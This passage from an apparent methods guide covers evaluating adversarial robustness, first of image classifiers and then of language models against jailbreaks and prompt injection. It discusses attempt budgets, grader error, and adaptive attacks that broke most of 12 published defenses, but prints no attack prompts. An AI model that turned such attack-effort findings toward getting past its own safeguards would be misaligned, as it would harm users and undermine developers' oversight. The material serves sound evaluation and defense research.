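Fenaux and Kerschbaum also needed each model's clean accuracy to calculate their corrected success score, but several papers didn't report it. They used the figure from another paper that had attacked the same type of network instead, and printed the result in italics to mark it as unreliable. Where they found no suitable substitute, they left the score blank.

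For some figures borrowed from other papers, the choice of source barely changes the score. LGV's white-box version succeeded 97.1% of the time on ResNet-50, a common network design. Two other papers report clean error rates of 24.39% and 23.85% for ResNet-50, so LGV's score is 0.883 or 0.886, depending on which rate is used.

The risk is greater with weak attacks. On another network, a version of LGV that didn't use the target's parameters succeeded 45.4% of the time and scored 0.149, calculated with a borrowed clean error rate of 23.81%. If the true error rate were five percentage points higher, the score would be 0.123, about a sixth lower.

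Borrowing a clean accuracy figure is even riskier for defended models, because training changes their clean accuracy. In the same survey, three defended versions of ResNet-50 misclassified 35.98%, 37.44% and 44.38% of clean images, so the architecture's name is not enough to identify the model.

Clean accuracy can help identify which model a paper attacked. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concluded that two papers had probably attacked the same TRADES network because both reported a clean error rate of 15.08%. They also found that one paper had listed a model under the wrong design name. Anyone copying borrowed figures into another table should label them in words, since italics are easily lost.

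### Taking one figure from a paper with many

A typical defense paper reports dozens of accuracies, but a survey or comparison may have room for only one. A good default is the result on the most complex dataset, under the strongest attack, at the ε in the defense's robustness claim.

Suppose a paper claims robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 and reports these (invented) accuracies:

| Dataset and ε | Attack | Accuracy |
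|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transfer attack | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 49% |

The figure to use is 49%, the lowest accuracy among the four CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Their average, 63%, doesn't measure accuracy against any attacker. A per-input worst case over the four attacks would be better still, if the paper gave one, and it couldn't be higher than 49%.

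The default has several exceptions:

- **A particular use.** Someone who needs a digit classifier should take the MNIST result.
- **A weak test on the hardest dataset.** An ImageNet result from 100 images and ten PGD steps is worth less than a thorough CIFAR-10 result. The comparison can use the CIFAR-10 figure and mention that the ImageNet test was weak.
- **An unusual ε.** If the defense claims robustness at 6/255 and its rivals claim it at 8/255, the 6/255 figure tests the claim, but only a result at a shared ε can rank the defenses.
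- **Several norms.** A defense that claims robustness under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ needs one figure for each.
- **An attack that breaks the rules.** A lower accuracy doesn't count if the perturbations exceeded ε.

The clean accuracy and robust accuracy have to come from the same model. Papers often present one version tuned for clean images and another tuned to resist attacks, and combining the best figure from each gives a pair of accuracies that neither version achieves.

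### Citing a defense that someone has broken

Carlini and colleagues insist that if a defense's designers reported 99% robust accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, others should cite 80%, because "the original result is wrong." Both figures are upper bounds on the defense's true robust accuracy, so the lower one is closer to it. Citing the higher figure can also lead researchers to build new defenses on an idea that has already failed.

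SABRE's published results are still in the conference proceedings, so a reader who looks only there will not learn that Carlini later reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. The designers later added a component that the original paper did not describe, so a citation should identify the version, and a good result for a revised version does not validate the original result.

Finding the later figure can take some searching. DEEPSEC's website still offered version 0.0 of the platform in January 2026 and did not mention the critique. RobustBench's column for best known robust accuracy helps for the models it lists. For other models, the reader can look for new attacks in papers that cite the defense.

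The later attack also needs to be checked to confirm that it uses the same model, norm and ε, and that its final images stay within the limit. Images from the first attack on the multi-resolution defense exceeded it.

### A short model report

The defense and all the numbers in this example are invented:

> The defense is a denoising filter followed by an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. It uses no randomness and rejects no inputs. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it has 85.2% clean accuracy and at most 49.8% robust accuracy (± 1.0 point of sampling error). The threat model is a white-box, untargeted attacker under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, for pixel values from 0 to 1. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies the original correctly and all four attacks in the table fail. The first three attacks come from version 1.2 of the public attack library, and Auto-PGD sets its own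 step size, starting at 16/255. The fourth is adaptive and treats the filter as the identity function on the backward pass. Its step size and loss gave the lowest accuracy in a trial on 500 training images. Doubling the number of steps lowered the combined accuracy by 0.1 points. Square Attack succeeded on two images where the gradient attacks failed. With no limit on ε, accuracy fell to 0%. A separate script reloaded every altered image, confirmed that no pixel had changed by more than 8/255, and ran the image through the original defense. At ε = 2/255 and 4/255, accuracy under the same four attacks was 76.0% and 66.4%. The evaluation and the robustness claim cover only the ℓ∞ norm. The public repository contains the code, the tested weights, a one-line command for classifying an image, and the result of each attack on each image.
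>
> | Attack | Loss | Search | Queries per image | Accuracy left |
> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Auto-PGD | Cross-entropy | 100 steps, 5 starts | 1,000 | 55.1% |
> | Targeted Auto-PGD | DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes, 1 start | 1,800 | 51.4% |
> | Square Attack | Margin | 5,000 tries, 1 start | 5,000 | 58.9% |
> | PGD with BPDA | Margin | 200 steps of 1/255, 10 starts | 4,000 | 50.6% |
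> | All four, per input | | | 11,800 | 49.8% |

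## Testing language models, which have no epsilon

Robust accuracy on images depends on a norm, an ε and a correct label for every input. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of any of these for large language models, which read and write text. Most tests cover two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to produce an answer its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, and the model follows them.

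### Why the image method does not carry over

An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to the original image so that the correct label stays the same. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, however the user words the request. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything, and that some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. But a few inputs clearly shouldn't count as attacks. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage already in the prompt reveals no new weakness. No general rule separates such trivial attacks from real ones.

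It is also harder to tell whether an attack succeeded. Anyone can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Even people struggle with this if they lack the expertise to tell whether a set of instructions would work. Prompt injection is easier to score, since a tester can often check whether the model took the action the attacker wanted.

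The search for adversarial inputs is also weaker. A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, but a word can only be replaced by another word, so gradients are a poor guide. Rando and colleagues describe automated optimization over text as close to random search. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an ordinary image classifier.

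Many important models are available only through an interface, and their owners may change them without notice. An evaluator should record the model version, date and settings, and save every answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) excluded commercial models partly because of the risk of unannounced changes. Submitting harmful text also often led to account suspensions, which could have biased the results by cutting some runs short.

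### Limits that can replace epsilon

Without a limit on the size of the change, a threat model can limit the attacker's effort:

| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Final answers the attacker may collect for each request | Work done before each attempt |
| Queries | Every call to the model, including calls made during a search | Work done on other models |
| Computing cost | All processing, including any helper models | Human skill |
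| Input length | Amount of text the attacker may add | Number of tries |
| Human hours | Time that testers spend | Their skill and their automated tools |

The choice of limit can decide which attack looks stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that compared two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The first attack collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for grading. The second ran a 500-step search for text to add to the request, then collected one answer. The success rates were 89% and 31%, and the study concluded that the first attack was more effective.

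Chouldechova and colleagues object that this compares the best of 392 tries with one try. But if queries are counted instead, the second attack has the larger budget, since it normally makes 512 queries per step, or 256,000 in all, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*. Limiting the number of attempts makes sense when a provider can notice repeated abuse and close the account, but it means little for a model whose weights anyone can download.

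Unlike ε, a limit on effort is one that an attacker with more resources can often exceed. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore assumes that the attacker has large computing resources, and argues that a defense offers no real computational security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. A result under a tight limit can still be useful, but it shows how much effort an attack takes, not whether one exists.

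### Success against the number of attempts

Papers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. When the attacker has several attempts, one success is normally enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Two reports could therefore give success rates of 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same model. An evaluator should plot the success rate against the number of attempts, just as a robustness curve plots accuracy against ε.

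A single budget can also rank attacks misleadingly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack with up to 25 answers per request beat a one-answer attack by 32 percentage points. When both could collect up to five answers, the first trailed by 50 points. (The change also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

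The simple formula assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that a tenth of the requests have a 9.1% chance per attempt and the rest have 0.1%. The average is still 1%, but success grows much more slowly:

| Attempts per request | All requests at 1% | Mixed requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66.9% |

The easy requests fall early, and the hard ones hold the average down. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreak data for several commercial models on 159 requests. On any one request, repeated attempts behaved as if they were independent. The average over requests, S(k), roughly followed a power law:

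$$-\log S(k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Here a and b are constants for each model and type of attack. When S(k) is close to 1, the left side is nearly the share of requests that remain unbroken. If b is 0.5, the attacker then needs four times as many attempts to halve that share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a law requires a particular concentration of requests with success rates near zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such concentration. The attack broke every request within the budget, and average success rose faster than a power law.

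Figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 also depart from the simple formula. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 79% within eight attempts. Some cases were presumably much harder than others, or attempts on the same case tended to fail together.

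Extrapolating beyond the tested number of attempts is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. A test with 100 attempts can't reliably distinguish a request that succeeds 0.1% of the time from one that never succeeds, and requests with such low success rates determine the result at 10,000 attempts. The formula also doesn't apply to attacks that learn from earlier refusals, because their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

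Every plot should include a baseline that repeats the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers vary widely, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, also using about 50 tries. The two experiments used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition may account for much of the jailbreak's apparent strength.

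### Which requests count as harmful

Another problem was that some of those 160 requests, all meant to break AI companies' usage rules, did not clearly do so. One only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. The original study had reported attack success above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

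Results can differ even between sensible sets of requests. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) finds that changing the source benchmark shifted the share of answers that were not refusals by 15.3 percentage points, with the same grader. An evaluator should therefore read the requests before using them, publish the list and report how often the model complies without an attack.

### How graders change the result

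Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so they use automatic graders. The crudest counts an answer as a success if it contains no standard refusal phrase. Others are classifiers trained for the task, or language models that follow written scoring instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on translating the request succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase check, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. For another attack, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases while the language model counted 56, so neither grader was consistently stricter.

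Graders of the same kind can still produce very different results. *The Missing Compliance Class* gave several language models the same 900 answers and the same scoring instructions. The smaller graders judged that 1.0% of the answers complied with the request, against a reference figure of 24.8%, because they classed compliant answers as evasive.

Human labels can be used to measure a grader's *recall*, the share of truly harmful answers it catches, and its *precision*, the share of answers it flags that are actually harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured both on 596 answers labelled by people. A dedicated classifier had 97.4% recall and 83.5% precision. Three general language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer changed these models' verdicts at least 57% of the time.

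Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a test with one attempt per request. If α is the true success rate, r the grader's recall and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

$$m=r\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models. On the first model's answers, the grader flags 90% of successful attacks (r) and 30% of failed ones (f), so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second's, r is 76% and f is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks 14 points safer, although the true rates are equal. The grader is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. A report therefore needs both error rates for each model and attack.

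With those rates, an evaluator can solve for the true value, α = (m − f)/(r − f). Some papers multiply the measured rate by the grader's precision, which ignores the harmful answers the grader missed. Precision also changes with the true rate. A grader with 90% recall that wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers has 90% precision when 50% of answers are harmful, but only 32% when 5% are. An evaluator therefore can't safely reuse a precision figure measured on another model.

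Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack that collects many answers and keeps the one that a grader rates most harmful. On one model, this attack had the highest reported success of those tested, but the lowest after correction for precision.

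The same paper reports that four graders did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. But people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contained few obvious refusals and was much harder than a normal test. Keeping only the 41 types of request that graders judged most accurately raised average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. This makes the scores more reliable but leaves out harms that are hard to recognize.

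The best safeguard is for people to check a random sample of the answers, including some the grader passed as harmless, and every success that a conclusion depends on. Testers also need a written definition of success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions it gave would not work. Someone estimating real danger would want a stricter rule.

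### Twelve defenses tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks chosen and adjusted for each defense. The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defenses, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. Many of those evaluations had used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general automated attack with little compute.

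The attack success rate against one defense, which trained a model on examples of prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Two other defenses added wording to help the model keep to the user's task. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. One filter did better, limiting the automated attack to a 71% success rate.

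People were still better than the automated methods at finding attacks. In a competition with over 500 participants, human testers found successful attacks in every scenario. On a selected set of cases, they had a 100% success rate as a group, compared with 69% for an automated search. The comparison favours the people because hundreds of them shared the work, but it shows that an automated search can miss many attacks.

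The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so grader error doesn't explain the result. However, they set out to learn whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that took. A defense that makes an attack take ten times as much effort could look as bad in this study as one that does nothing.

### What laboratories and institutes report

AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The Claude Opus 4.6 card separates prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, which shows differences that a single average would hide. According to VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the attack's success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% in the graphical interface. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

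Headline claims are often harder to interpret. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. It doesn't state how many attempts or hours the search took, so readers have to look for those limits in the detailed robustness sections. The card does identify which version each test used, which matters because the two versions share weights but have different safeguards.

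OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if both models faced the same test, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how often an attacker succeeds after repeated attempts. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. The real figure could be much lower if Astra's failures were concentrated on a few requests.

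Companies and outside testers may also disagree about what counts as success. SecurityWeek reports that someone claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic later published a draft scale for jailbreak severity. Readers can learn more from a scale than from a yes-or-no count, provided testers settle the categories before they see the results.

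The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long experts take to break a model's safeguards. Its red team, led by Xander Davies, looks for what he calls *universal jailbreaks*, reusable methods that keep producing accurate harmful information over many interactions. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the difference as 40-fold. The team still broke every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

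Hours are easy to understand, but they depend on the testers' skill, their tools and the kind of request. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for some other harmful content. The Star describes a test in which a program sent thousands of prompts, so a few hours of human time can include many queries.

Luck also affects these times. If each time comes from a single search, and every hour of searching has the same chance of success, two equally robust models would differ by a factor of 40 or more only about 5% of the time. They would differ by a factor of 1.4 or more, as 5 and 7 hours do, about 83% of the time. The 40-fold gap therefore probably reflects a real improvement, while the difference between six and seven hours is almost no evidence of one.

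### Fixed benchmarks and adaptive tests

A fixed benchmark runs the same requests and attacks on every model. It is practical to repeat after each update, and other researchers can reproduce it if the model is still available. It can also show whether an old weakness has returned. OpenAI uses regression tests this way to check GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, and adds new rounds of automated attacks.

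Developers can train against a fixed benchmark, deliberately or not. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Adaptive testing avoids this problem but has the same drawbacks as it does for images, and the paper warns that its own figures can't be used to rank the 12 defenses.

Rando and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose. Showing that a deployed model can cause harm is useful even without measuring the harm precisely. For scientific progress, they recommend narrow problems, each with a formal definition like the one ε once provided for images. Researchers could, for example, limit the attacker to adding a fixed amount of text. Others reply that the field has avoided such limits because real attackers don't obey them.

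An evaluator can keep much of a benchmark's comparability by fixing everything except the attack. Each defense is then tested on the same requests, with the same definition of success and the same checked grader. Attackers get the same number of attempts and hours against each defense and can use them however they like. As with images, fixed attacks are only a first test. For adaptive attacks, the report should show the success rate at several limits on attempts and hours, up to the largest tested.
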